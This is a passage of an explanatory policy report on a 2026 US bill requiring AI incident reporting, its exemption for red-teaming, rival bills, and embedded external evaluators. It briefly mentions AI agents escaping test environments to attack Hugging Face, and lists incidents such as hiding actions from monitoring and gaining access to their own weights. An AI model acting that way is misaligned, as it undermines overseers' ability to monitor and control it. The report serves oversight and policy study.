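If companies stopped running these tests, they would release models knowing less about what the models can do. Legal threats could also discourage companies from being honest about incidents. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents that no victim had reported. A company that expects a subpoena for what it finds may be less eager to look. A duty to report that applied to every company would reduce this problem, because companies would also be penalized for staying silent.

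### The AI Kill Switch Act and its exemption

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order them to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The requirement would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

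Covered incidents include an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Gaining such access would be an early step in self-replication by a closed model. These incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

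Every accident that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in the summer began in a structured test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the emergency powers in the bill, even though the bill's sponsors cited that attack when they announced the bill.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have left is arguably no longer controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could still rely on that phrase. Another obstacle to applying the bill is that it covers only companies that offer the technology to others, and OpenAI had never offered the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, might have brought the incident under the law.

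Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the exemption was not a response to the attack. The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill ten days later, and it still contained the exemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An exemption for tests makes sense in general, since evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report it constantly. Limiting it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep that benefit and, in principle, make all three summer cases reportable, though the law would not apply to AISI, a British government body.

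Even without the exemption, the public might learn little, because freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information in companies' reports. The 15-day limit would not have sped up OpenAI's disclosure, which came two days after the alert that led to the discovery. The bill does not cover academic and non-commercial systems, so it would not govern what groups like Palisade or the Toronto team publish. A company also could not shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded.

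At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Moran has also introduced a competing bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would have certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Another competing bill, the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up federal oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding new requirements on incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no revised text has followed.

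### Evaluators who stay inside the company

AI companies have started to give outsiders longer access. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the staff publish.

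OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address the shortage of time that hampered the August investigation. Evaluators who already know a company's systems can start work as soon as something goes wrong, and might notice the problem before the company does. Like the summer terms, OpenAI's agreements include an agreed scope and a right to redact. If the scope excludes training or the company's own response, embedded assessors will face the same gaps as the August investigators.

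These evaluators also lack the legal powers of bank examiners and are there because the companies invited them. METR has staff or agreements at both companies, and much of the outside scrutiny therefore depends on the companies continuing to admit this one non-profit. An early test of the evaluators' independence will be whether an embedded team publishes something its host would have preferred to leave out.
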